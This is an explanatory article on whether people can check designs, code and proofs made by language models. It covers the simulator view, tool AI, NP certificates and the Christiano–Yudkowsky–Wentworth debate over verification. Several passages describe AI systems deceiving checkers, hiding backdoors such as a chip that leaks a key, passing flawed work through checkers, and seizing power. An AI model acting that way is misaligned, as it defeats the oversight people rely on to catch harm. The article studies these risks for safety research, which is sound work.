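# Checking designs, code and proofs written by text-prediction models

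## Using a text predictor as a tool, and what it means to check its work

A text-prediction model is a program trained to estimate which text comes next in a document. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants all start out as text-prediction models. Given the opening of a document, such a model can write the rest, which may be something its users could not have produced themselves, such as a chip design, a program, or a proof of an open conjecture. Whether they can use the model as a tool depends on whether they can tell a good product from a flawed one, and on how much work that takes. The flaw may also be sabotage, meaning it is there to do harm and escape notice.

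### From prediction to product

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a model by having it predict each token in existing text from the tokens before it. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus for the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of the sentence "The answer is a question". It yields four predictions, starting with "answer" after "The" and "is" after "The answer". Each time, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to reduce the log loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if *p* is 1 and about 4.6 if *p* is 1/100. When more than one token could come next, the average loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows that text.

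To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A user who wants a finished product such as a design, program or proof therefore writes the start of a document in which it would appear. For a multiplier circuit, the user might write the title of an engineering report, the name of a respected design team, the requirements, and the heading "Final design", so that the most likely continuation is a design.

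Researchers call this choice of opening text conditioning, and it can greatly affect the answer. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells janus's story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart answer. The first time, the model was continuing a text in which someone asks a question, and in such texts a bad answer often follows.

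Training a model to predict text pushes its output towards realism, which does not guarantee truth. If documents like the one in the prompt usually contain mistakes, an accurate prediction will contain mistakes too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a prompt can specify only what someone might observe, not the underlying facts, so a user cannot simply ask for the truth. If the prompt says "here is a correct proof", someone still has to check the proof that follows.

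### The hope for a tool that is not an agent

Here, a tool returns an output for people to inspect and use, and takes no action of its own. An agent chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The hope that very capable AI could be a tool predates today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

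Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user. Agents and tools both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool only displays it, with its likely consequences and the main alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in nearly all existing software. He also thought that a tool would be far safer than an agent, because its instructions would be to calculate and display A, not to bring anything about, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone.

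Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the display step hides much of the difficulty. A system that plans better than people must also select what information about the plan to show them, and they may be unable to judge it. If the system recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, Yudkowsky wrote, people could not verify that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Readers who commented on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, added two more objections. Some harm might come from people carrying out a large and complicated plan that they didn't understand. And a system administrator described giving any script that answers questions reliably the power to act on its answers, so as to stop being bothered by it, which is roughly what has happened with language models.

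Karnofsky's tool still calculated a best action. Text predictors revived the hope in 2022 because their training does not involve choosing a best action. *Simulators* contrasts two training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, so the model may well come to favour certain consequences. In next-token training, the program compares each prediction with a text that already exists, and nobody evaluates the effects of text the model has produced. Training would not have rewarded the model for influencing the world to make future text more predictable, and janus saw no reason to expect it to learn such behaviour.

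In this view, the model is a simulator, comparable to the laws of physics, and the characters and authors in its text are what it simulates. They can differ completely from the model. A model with no aims of its own can continue the diary of someone who has many, and a more accurate model does not necessarily simulate better people. So a pure predictor, despite having no motive to sabotage a chip design, may write a sabotaged one if the document so far looks like a saboteur's work.

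Hubinger and colleagues developed the proposal most fully. They wanted to get slightly superhuman work out of a predictor, for example by conditioning it on a researcher starting a project and then asking for an observation of the outcome a year later. They expected prediction to be easier to instil faithfully than other training goals because it is a simple objective. But they conceded that a model's performance does not reveal what goes on inside it, which could be anything from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

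### What changes with the models of 2026

The pure predictor is an idealisation of the strongest models of late 2026. Their developers train them further by reinforcement learning, and people mostly run them as agents, which write code, execute it, read the results and try again. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) describes a public project, Open Goat, in which AI agents work on a famous open problem and can earn credit by disproving each other's ideas.

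Early users of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters reward good answers, disagreed about how much of the simulator picture still applies after such training. Alexander thought the trained model still only simulates, but now always plays the same helpful assistant. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure that prediction was still the best description. Either way, the argument from *Simulators* loses its premise, because reinforcement learning samples the model's outputs and scores their results. This also creates a problem for checking, because if the score comes from a checker, training favours whatever passes that checker, including flaws it misses.

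An engineer who receives a circuit layout still has to accept or reject it, whether a predictor wrote it in one pass or a team of agents worked on it for a week. Likewise, whether the logical steps of a proof are valid doesn't depend on who wrote them. But with agents, the engineer can no longer assume that the product is the only thing to examine, because an agent also takes actions while it works, and inspecting the finished layout will not reveal them.

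### Specifications, checkers and their errors

A specification states what an artefact must do or prove, precisely enough to check the artefact against it. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers needs only a one-line specification, that the output equals the sum of the inputs for every pair of inputs. "A safe bridge" is not yet a specification, because it leaves "safe" undefined. A checker is whatever accepts or rejects the artefact, which may be a person, a test suite, a proof-checking program or another model.

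Checkers make mistakes in both directions. In a false acceptance the checker passes a bad artefact, and in a false rejection it turns away a good one. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad artefacts that the checker passes. It is easy to confuse with the figure a user actually cares about, the share of passed artefacts that are bad, which also depends on how often the model fails. Write *b* for the share of the model's artefacts that are bad, *α* for the false acceptance rate and *β* for the false rejection rate. Then

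share of accepted artefacts that are bad = *bα* / (*bα* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *β*)).

A checker with *α* = 5% and *β* = 10% accepts 5% of bad artefacts and rejects 10% of good ones. If one artefact in ten is bad, about 0.6% of what it accepts is bad. If nine in ten are bad, as one might expect on a problem near the limit of the model's ability, the figure is 33%. Retrying increases the risk. If the model cannot do the task at all and the user keeps asking until something passes, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of 100 bad attempts is over 99%, assuming its errors are independent.

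These rates also depend on where the artefacts come from. A test suite that catches nearly all ordinary mistakes may catch few flaws that someone designed to get past it.

A design can be slow to check even when its specification is precise. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Anyone who wants to be sure the adder is correct needs some basis for confidence other than exhaustive testing.

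### Certificates and the class NP

One such ground is a certificate: extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of the idea. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class NP by means of a checking relation *R*(*w*, *y*), a yes-or-no test on two strings, where *w* is an instance of the problem and *y* is a proposed certificate. A set *L* of strings is in NP if there are a fixed number *k* and a polynomial-time test *R* such that, for every string *w*,

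*w* ∈ *L* if and only if there is a *y* with |*y*| ≤ |*w*|ᵏ and *R*(*w*, *y*).

The bars denote length, and "polynomial-time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. So every instance whose answer is yes has a reasonably short certificate that passes a fast test, and no other instance has one. Cook's example is the composite numbers, where the certificate is a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. For instance, 83 is a certificate for 8,051, which a single division confirms. GeekRadar's example is a map with six stops and eight connections, where the question is whether some route visits every stop exactly once, and the certificate is such a route.

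The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* page shortens the two definitions to "easy to find" for P and "easy to check" for NP. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is true. Most complexity theorists believe it is not, and that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. The prime factors of a large number are the usual candidate. Anyone can check them by multiplying them together, but online encryption depends on the difficulty of finding them.

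Konstantin Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026. Shortly before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computations built only from additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle P versus NP, because such computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and a task that is too hard for them could still be easy for a normal computer. Fortnow judged P versus NP to be "far out of reach for man or machine".

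A proof that P ≠ NP would be of limited use to someone using a text predictor. It would concern only problems whose answers are quick to check, because that is how NP is defined, and would not show which engineering problems are of that kind. Cook writes that if P = NP, computers could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, but that for airplane wings, physical theories or music the benefit would depend on having an efficient way to recognise a good result. The theory also deals with worst cases and growth rates, so P ≠ NP is compatible with fast methods that work on most inputs, and a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial although no computer could finish it for *n* = 10.

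A less familiar limit matters more for designs and code. An NP certificate shows that something exists, such as a divisor or a route, but a circuit is correct only if it works on every input. One wrong sum is enough to prove that an adder is broken, but proving it correct means ruling out errors on all inputs. Cook's standard example of such a problem is deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of values to its variables. Theorists conjecture that this problem lies outside NP, or equivalently that no formal proof system has short proofs for all the formulas that are true under every assignment. If they are right, some correct circuits have no short certificate of their correctness. The circuits that engineers want may all have one, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

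### Four views

People disagree about what this implies for relying on such models. Some hold that checking is much easier than making, so users can let the model write, test the results, and keep what passes. Others reply that people cannot check the outputs that matter most, because they may be unable to judge an artefact they could not have made. Another proposal is to have the model supply a machine-checkable proof with the artefact, which a small program that people already trust would then check. Hubinger and colleagues look for grounds for trust in how the model came to predict the text, including which author and what sort of document the prompt led it to continue.

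## The view that checking is much easier than making

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One was that people could not check the AI's most important plans. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems acting in line with human interests, responded with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with much of the list, including that AI systems had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity. But he wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

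If so, users' inability to make an artefact is little evidence that they cannot judge it. AI systems could even help with research on their own safety by suggesting ideas, finding problems in them and proposing changes, while people decided what to keep. Christiano expected systems to do some of this well before they could double the pace of AI research. He gave almost no argument for the point about verification, though, and added that it was not part of his central plans. He gave examples later, when a reader asked for five or ten from different fields.

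### What a checker can skip

Christiano began with the field he knew best, theoretical computer science. A mediocre researcher there can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and he thought this was equally true of ideas that nobody has yet formalised. Someone writing a proof has to decide what to prove and may spend years on approaches that fail, while a referee reads only the approach that worked. Machine learning papers are harder to check because their claims rest on experiments, and a paper rarely contains enough data to judge them. The checker needs the code, or a second group to repeat the work.

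Christiano's claim about software assumes that the checker can use the program, and that its author clearly explains what they did and why and writes good tests. A reviewer can then give a sorting program a million numbers and confirm that the same numbers come out in order, without knowing how the program sorts. But an author who has misread the requirement will probably write tests that contain the same mistake, so the reviewer needs to add some of their own.

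In physics, one of the examples was general relativity. Einstein worked on the theory for about eight years, but a student can test it against the orbit of Mercury in a few minutes. It predicts that the orbit turns slightly with each revolution, by an extra

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit, and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, which adds up to about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had already measured an unexplained drift of that size.

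The student doesn't have to search for the theory, but relies on measurements that already exist. When someone has to collect the evidence first, checking can take far more work than making. A few theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists confirmed it only in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. Christiano argued, correctly, that verifying how the collider supports a claim is easier than designing and building it, but someone had to build it before there was any evidence to verify.

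Christiano's last example was a graphics processor or a quantum computer. He thought it completely clear that checking one is easier than building one if the checker can run experiments on it. A buyer can time a processor on programs with known answers and check its results without knowing how to manufacture chips. But a text predictor supplies only the design, and the user may have to pay to build it before running any experiment. Christiano thought that evaluating a design and its manufacturing process was also almost certainly easier than producing them, but he had less first-hand experience of this.

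Whether a quantum computer's output is easy to check also depends on the job. Prime factors are easy to check, but much of the field's attention has gone to sampling, according to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025). In sampling, the machine runs a random circuit and outputs strings of bits, some of which should come up more often than others. To check this directly, an ordinary computer has to calculate the probabilities of the strings, and a circuit of *n* quantum bits, or qubits, has 2ⁿ possible strings.

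The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts the limit of direct checking at around 50 qubits, or about 10¹⁵ strings. Beyond that, researchers use indirect evidence, such as the machine's error rate on an easier computation. Sampling is therefore hardest to check in the cases where a quantum computer outperforms ordinary ones. Quantum Frontiers reported that attention was shifting to tasks with checkable answers, though no quantum computer could yet factor numbers that ordinary computers can't.

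Christiano extended the claim to philosophy papers, futurism and ideas for making AI safe, particularly if they come with a convincing justification. He admitted that there was less objective evidence here and that other people had different intuitions.

Other researchers give everyday examples. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, observes that working out which smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one, though he allows for exceptions to the general pattern in cryptography. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku and Instagram, whose code takes a team of engineers years to write although people can quickly check that the site works. How easy that check is depends on what "works" includes, since a visitor can see within minutes that the photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

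### A puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers

A logic puzzle illustrates the size of the difference. It has 100 variables, each true or false, and 430 clauses such as "*x*₃ is true, or *x*₁₇ is false, or *x*₆₂ is true". A solution must satisfy at least one of the three conditions in every clause. Checking a proposed solution takes at most three lookups per clause, or 1,290 in all. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to assign the values, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to try them all.

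Good solving programs rule out huge groups of assignments at once instead of trying each one, and they typically finish a puzzle of this size in under a second, so 2¹⁰⁰ greatly exaggerates the work needed to find an answer. The gap between checking and finding becomes important in larger puzzles, because the number of lookups needed to check an answer grows only in proportion to the number of clauses, while no known method is guaranteed to find a solution in polynomial time.

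The check also covers the whole requirement, so its false acceptance rate is zero. Asking for a hundred answers adds no risk of accepting a wrong one, and it doesn't matter whether the answer that passes came from an expert, a text predictor or an enemy.

The 1,290 lookups are useless for checking an answer that the puzzle has no solution, because that answer, like a claim that a circuit is correct, covers every case. But some problems have certificates even for claims of this kind, as the mathematician John D. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. One is linear programming, where the task is to make a weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits.

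For example, suppose a factory makes *x* tonnes of one product and *y* tonnes of another, and wants the largest possible total, *x* + *y*. Its supplies impose two limits, *x* + 2*y* ≤ 4 and 3*x* + *y* ≤ 6. The plan *x* = 1.6, *y* = 1.2 stays within both and gives a total of 2.8. To show that no plan does better, the solver can supply two numbers, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the first limit by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, then adding them, gives *x* + *y* ≤ 2.8. Cook notes that in larger problems of this kind, a phone might be able to verify a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

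### Makers who only want to pass

Few real products can be checked as completely as the puzzle, so a dishonest maker has room to cheat. A reader asked Christiano whether verification is still easier when the maker is an adversary. He replied that people who try their hardest to make something others will think is useful hardware for machine learning will typically end up making useful hardware. He was sure that someone could instead set out to make hardware that only seems useful, but thought this much harder than making the real thing. He also thought that recognising an argument that exposes the fake would be much easier than designing the fake.

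Whether fooling evaluators is easier than doing good work depends on how thorough the evaluation is. In another discussion that year, Christiano accepted that fooling people is obviously easier if the evaluation is short. If it is long and includes similarly informed critics who point out holes, he thought good work quickly becomes easier, though this varies with the kind of work. A chip that has to pass 20 known benchmark programs could store the 20 answers. If the buyer chooses the programs after delivery, from millions of possibilities, it may be easier to build a fast chip than to fake one.

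But a saboteur could design a chip that runs every benchmark quickly and also reveals an encryption key when it receives one particular input. This may take hardly more work than designing a chip without the backdoor. Because the sabotaged chip really is useful, the difficulty of faking usefulness offers no protection. The argument then depends on Christiano's other point, that exposing a fake is easier than making one.

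A commenter made a similar argument about software under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, because attackers can concentrate on a single place while defenders have to cover everything. But a correct claim that the code has a flaw is usually quite easy to verify, and anyone who doubts the reasoning can watch the finder break in. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

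Someone still has to find the flaw first. Another commenter objected that users could keep fixing each problem an AI reported without ever having reason to believe that none were left. A lack of reports is good evidence only if the critics would probably have found any serious flaw.

### Rejecting whatever is hard to check

Wentworth's post gave an example in which making is easier than checking: anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The commenter replied that users don't need such a method. If they ask for a program that stops and receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the standard rules of arithmetic, they can say "try again".

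The commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means, but the user can ask for a taller pile. Engineers do something similar when they design with a wide safety margin. Another commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* pointed out that most websites have users post in a simpler format instead of raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML. The simpler format makes harmful content much easier to keep out.

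A user who can refuse an artefact therefore doesn't need every good one to be easy to check, as long as the model can write one that is. For some tasks no such artefact may exist, and the user then gets nothing however often they ask. That is still safer than accepting something they can't judge.

Refusing unclear work can also raise the share of accepted work that is bad. Suppose that half of a model's programs are bad, 45% are good but too tangled to check, and 5% are good and clear. A user who insists on clarity will need around 20 attempts to get a program that passes. If 1% of the bad programs also pass, the user accepts 50 good programs and 5 bad ones out of every 1,000 attempts, so one accepted program in 11 is bad. If the user could also check the tangled programs, with the same 1% error, about one in 100 would be bad.

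Demanding clarity leaves the user worse off unless it makes bad programs easier to catch. In this example, it would need to cut the 1% to 0.1% just to make up for the good programs lost. It may well do so for honest errors, which are easier to spot in clear code. Wentworth doubted that it would work against an adversary, who would look for programs that seem clear but still fool the user.

### Easier, easy, and easy enough

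People in this debate often misunderstand one another because they don't distinguish three claims. The first, that checking is easier than making, compares the difficulty of two tasks. The second, that checking is easy, concerns only checking. The third is that checking is easy enough to rely on, and users need to know whether it is true.

Making an artefact takes some effort *M*, and checking it with a false acceptance rate of *ε* takes effort *V*(*ε*). Checking is easier than making if *V*(*ε*) < *M*, and easy if *V*(*ε*) is small, whatever the size of *M*. It is easy enough to rely on if the user can put in *V*(*ε*) for an *ε* low enough for the stakes. A processor that takes 1,000 engineer-years to design and 50 to check is 20 times easier to check than to make, but a company with five qualified engineers would need ten years to check it. One reader of Christiano's 2022 post agreed that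 verification is much easier than generation but denied that it is generally "easy enough".

Whether checking is easier than making depends on which work people count. Christiano thought there was basically no question that recognising a good encryption system is easier than generating one. Another researcher replied that designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken only a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise good ciphers, which included discovering the kinds of attack they must withstand. Nobody has to repeat all that research for each new cipher, though. Checking takes little effort for people who already have the expertise, but people checking work in an unfamiliar field may have to acquire it first.

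The distinction between "easier" and "easy" came into dispute in 2024, when Wentworth tried to trace most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to a single belief (*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*). His best guess was that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth argued against this by pointing to hidden faults in ordinary household goods.

Christiano did not reply, but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who shares much of his view, objected in the comments that this was a completely different claim from "verification is easier than generation". Shah didn't much care whether a refrigerator had faults that buyers miss, unless creating a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing those faults. Mark Xu, a former colleague of Christiano's, also thought the description inaccurate. He wrote that Christiano considers it hard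 to verify whether a job candidate is any good.

Shah was right about what Christiano had claimed in 2022, but a user deciding whether to accept a design also needs to know how many flaws the check will miss. The commenter who defended asking again argued that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, not a very high one. That is reasonable if each fraud does limited damage and the user can stop relying on a model after catching it, but much less reasonable if a single missed flaw could be disastrous. In the discussion of his 2024 post, Wentworth argued that people cannot safely delegate the work if their survival depends on even one property that they cannot easily check.

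## The view that people cannot check the outputs that matter most

Christiano's examples were ordinary products of research and engineering, but Yudkowsky was writing about something much rarer. Much of his 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, depends on the idea of a "pivotal act", which means using an AI to do something that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning every graphics processor on Earth. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only slightly overstates the power that such an act would need.

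### Yudkowsky's argument

Points 28 to 30 of the list amount to two premises and two conclusions:

1. People ask the AI for the output because they could not have worked it out themselves. Its usefulness therefore rests on facts they lack, at the very least the fact that these steps lead to the result they want.
2. The output takes effect by way of the real world, which is huge and which people only partly know.
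3. So people cannot work out all its results by inspecting it beforehand.
4. So no output is both powerful enough to be a pivotal act and easy enough for people to check that they can use it safely.

According to point 31, an AI that understands its own situation can also choose its outputs to deceive people, including about how clever it is.

In point 36, Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not see why the air comes out cold. The machine compresses a gas until it turns into a liquid and gives off heat outdoors, then lets the liquid evaporate indoors, where it takes up heat from the room. A reader who doesn't know how pressure affects boiling couldn't work this out from the pipes and pump. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that people understand their own minds so poorly that they might watch an AI's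 strategy for manipulating them and not understand why it worked. The example applies just as well to engineering designs.

The thirteenth-century reader could build the machine and feel whether it cools the room. That test would not show whether the gas in the pipes is poisonous, as several early refrigerants were. Yudkowsky asks for a check before any trial because he is thinking of outputs whose failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

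The argument is weakest where it moves from the two premises to the first conclusion, because people can lack a fact and still be able to confirm it. Someone who asks for a divisor of 8,051, for example, doesn't know the answer but can check it quickly. The first premise is true of every answer worth asking for, including those that take seconds to check, so the argument needs the stronger premise that people could not confirm the missing facts even after the AI had stated and explained them. A teacher could show the thirteenth-century reader that strong spirits cool the skin as they dry, and then build on that. Nobody knows how long such lessons would take for a technology far beyond today's.

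In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" that AI systems will understand many things people don't. He thought they might instead know much the same things slightly better, or think faster, and that they might build up their science through explicit reasoning that people would recognise.

The second premise is strongest for things that act on the world, such as a new organism or reactor, which can cause harm in ways that nobody thought to model. A proof's validity, by contrast, doesn't depend on conditions around it or on how people use it. Even for organisms and reactors, engineers only need to rule out unacceptable results, not foresee every result as the argument seems to require. That is still hard when those results include human extinction and the design relies on unfamiliar physics.

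The last conclusion also depends on the claim that a pivotal act is needed, which Christiano rejected. He thought AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advances in safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, and people might be able to check each of those. But Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the list that outputs weak enough to be safe won't stop a less careful developer from destroying the world a few months later.

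Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's points in August 2022. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, the points they agreed with most included point 36 and point 28, that people cannot foresee all the options a powerful AI will search. They were divided over point 30, which contains the final conclusion. One member disagreed with it, arguing that verification is easier than generation, and another objected to the idea of a pivotal act. On point 29, about the real world, a member who mostly agreed thought people might still be able to judge an output's consequences by evaluating the reasoning behind it. The ratings are rough, because some members worked from one-sentence summaries and many agreed with a point without agreeing on how much danger it implied.

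Yudkowsky supports point 30 with a comparison to human deception, arguing that nobody could guarantee they had understood every effect of a plan from an equally clever person who was trying to fool them. A pure predictor, however, need not be trying to fool anyone. Wentworth makes a separate case against relying on checks, most of which applies even if the AI is neither hostile nor far beyond human ability.

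### Programs that halt

As part of the case for this view, Wentworth traced the belief that checking is easy to people who think about P and NP. He wrote that it is not very impressive that checking solutions is easier than finding them when the problems were chosen because their solutions are easy to check.

His counterexample was the program that halts, or eventually stops. Making one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But running an unfamiliar program for a while doesn't settle whether it halts, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day. And no program can give the right answer in every case, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936:

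1. Suppose that a program *H* could take any program *p* and any input *x* and always answer correctly whether *p* halts on *x*.
2. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes a program *p*, uses *H* to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. If *H* answers "halts", *D* loops forever. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops.
3. Now run *D* on its own text. If *H* answers that *D* halts, *D* loops forever, and if *H* answers that *D* runs forever, *D* stops.
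4. *H* is wrong either way, so there can be no such program.

The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a user who can ask the model for another program has to judge only the one they accept. If that program contains no loops and no functions that call themselves, a glance is enough to tell that it halts. One reader pointed out that the example matters for AI only if an AI can produce some particular outputs more easily than people can verify them.

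People cannot check some outputs. For example, a computer can quickly find two 500-digit primes and multiply them. Someone given only the product would, as far as anyone knows, have to factor it to tell whether it is the product of exactly two primes. No ordinary computer can factor a number that large. Checking is easy if the maker also supplies the two primes. Users can therefore remove the maker's advantage in cases like this by insisting on seeing the working, as long as the maker has some to show.

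Wentworth answered that checking is hard because the checker has to cope with whatever comes in, especially if an adversary chooses it. He argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If the penalty for missing one were death, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter who had defended asking again replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if the penalty for making an error were death.

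The commenter also said they had never seen a software flaw that was hard to recognise once someone had pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter gave a good answer, which was that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. Users can learn little from the halting example about programs they are free to reject. Wentworth's other example is harder to answer because the user in it has no reason to reject anything.

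### The fusion power generator

Wentworth first told the story in 2020, in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. In the story, set a few years later, someone prompts GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language model GPT-3, to design a fusion power generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The user builds GPT-N's design, finds that it works as advertised, and shares the plans online. Soon the whole world has cheap, clean power.

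The user never thinks to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would answer yes, but nothing in the prompt calls for that information. Once the plans are in wide use, other people eventually work it out. Anyone can then build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage, and there is no way to take the plans back.

In the story, the generator meets the whole specification, GPT-N's answers are truthful, and one more question would have produced the warning. Wentworth concluded that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. He compared a tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. People can see how a saw might hurt them, but a powerful AI is meant to work on problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to see the dangers in those problems.

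One commenter objected that this was obvious, since a knife isn't safe either and nobody gives one to a baby. The commenter wrote that the usual argument for tool AI is only that a tool would not be working against its users. That is a fair defence of Karnofsky's hope, and the story does not refute it, since GPT-N is not trying to harm anyone.

Wentworth replied that it matters who has to avoid the mistake. Designers who deal with a danger themselves take the risk once, whereas leaving it to users repeats the risk with every use. If each use carries a 0.1% chance that someone overlooks a serious danger, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 1,000 uses, and more than 99% over 5,000. The commenter answered that people learn, and that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total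 risk over all time stays below 2%. Which calculation applies depends on whether people survive the early mistakes and can tell what caused them.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with getting such a design from a text predictor. Suppose that any simple fusion reactor could be turned into a bomb, and that 99% of the people able to invent one would realise this and keep quiet. Then the articles explaining how to build one would all come from the other 1%. A user who prompts the model with the opening of such an article is asking it to write as somebody who missed the danger. Wentworth assumed that GPT-N would answer the question about bombs truthfully, but a pure predictor might answer no, as that author sincerely would.

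The bomb is in some ways a poor example of a question that nobody thinks of, because most people have heard of hydrogen bombs and any physicist would ask about them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth offers leaded petrol as a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal the damage. But people did think to ask about the lead. Doctors warned about it at a conference that the US Surgeon General called in 1925, after several workers had died making the additive, and people still went ahead with leaded petrol.

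Air conditioners are a better example. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe replacements for poisonous refrigerants. The new gases passed the obvious tests, since they neither burned nor poisoned anyone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

Wentworth argues from such cases that in most fields the hard part of expertise is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, so recognising good work takes much of the knowledge needed to do it. A customer acting alone can see that a program runs but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it. But questions are easy to pass on. Since 1974, anyone assessing a new refrigerant has been able to ask about ozone without repeating Molina and Rowland's work. Wentworth's claim therefore applies mainly to new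 kinds of design, for which nobody has yet worked out what to ask.

### Asking the model what to ask

Wentworth used another story to argue that having the AI suggest the questions would not solve this problem. A medieval lord is at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees the enemy pile dung on a cloth over a hole, run water through it, and mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. To him it looks no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar and spot holes in his defences. However long the two argue, he lacks the background to judge which is right.

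The lord could make some of the powder and test it. Wentworth doubted this was wise, because the lord would be mixing explosives at home, following a procedure he didn't understand from an AI that might not be friendly. Still, testing a pinch of powder with a long fuse would show which of the two advisers was right, at little risk. The lord's main difficulty is that he again has to take an adviser's word that a pinch is safe. Testing works better than Wentworth allows when a small, harmless test can settle the question, but no such test would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

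Another suggestion was to ask GPT-N a broader question, such as whether sharing the plans is a good idea, so that the user would not need to have thought of bombs. In a comment on Wentworth's post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris similarly proposed asking the AI whether people will be happy with the outcome of what it has just suggested.

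Wentworth saw three ways for this to fail. First, people might not ask, because large organisations work badly. Second, the answer might be unrelated to the information the AI has. GPT-3, for example, would respond with whatever text usually follows such a question. A colleague might look inside the model, find no sign of deception, and trust the answer, even though the model had produced it without evaluating the question. Third, an accurate answer might cover only the effects that people would notice and leave out those that would upset them if they knew.

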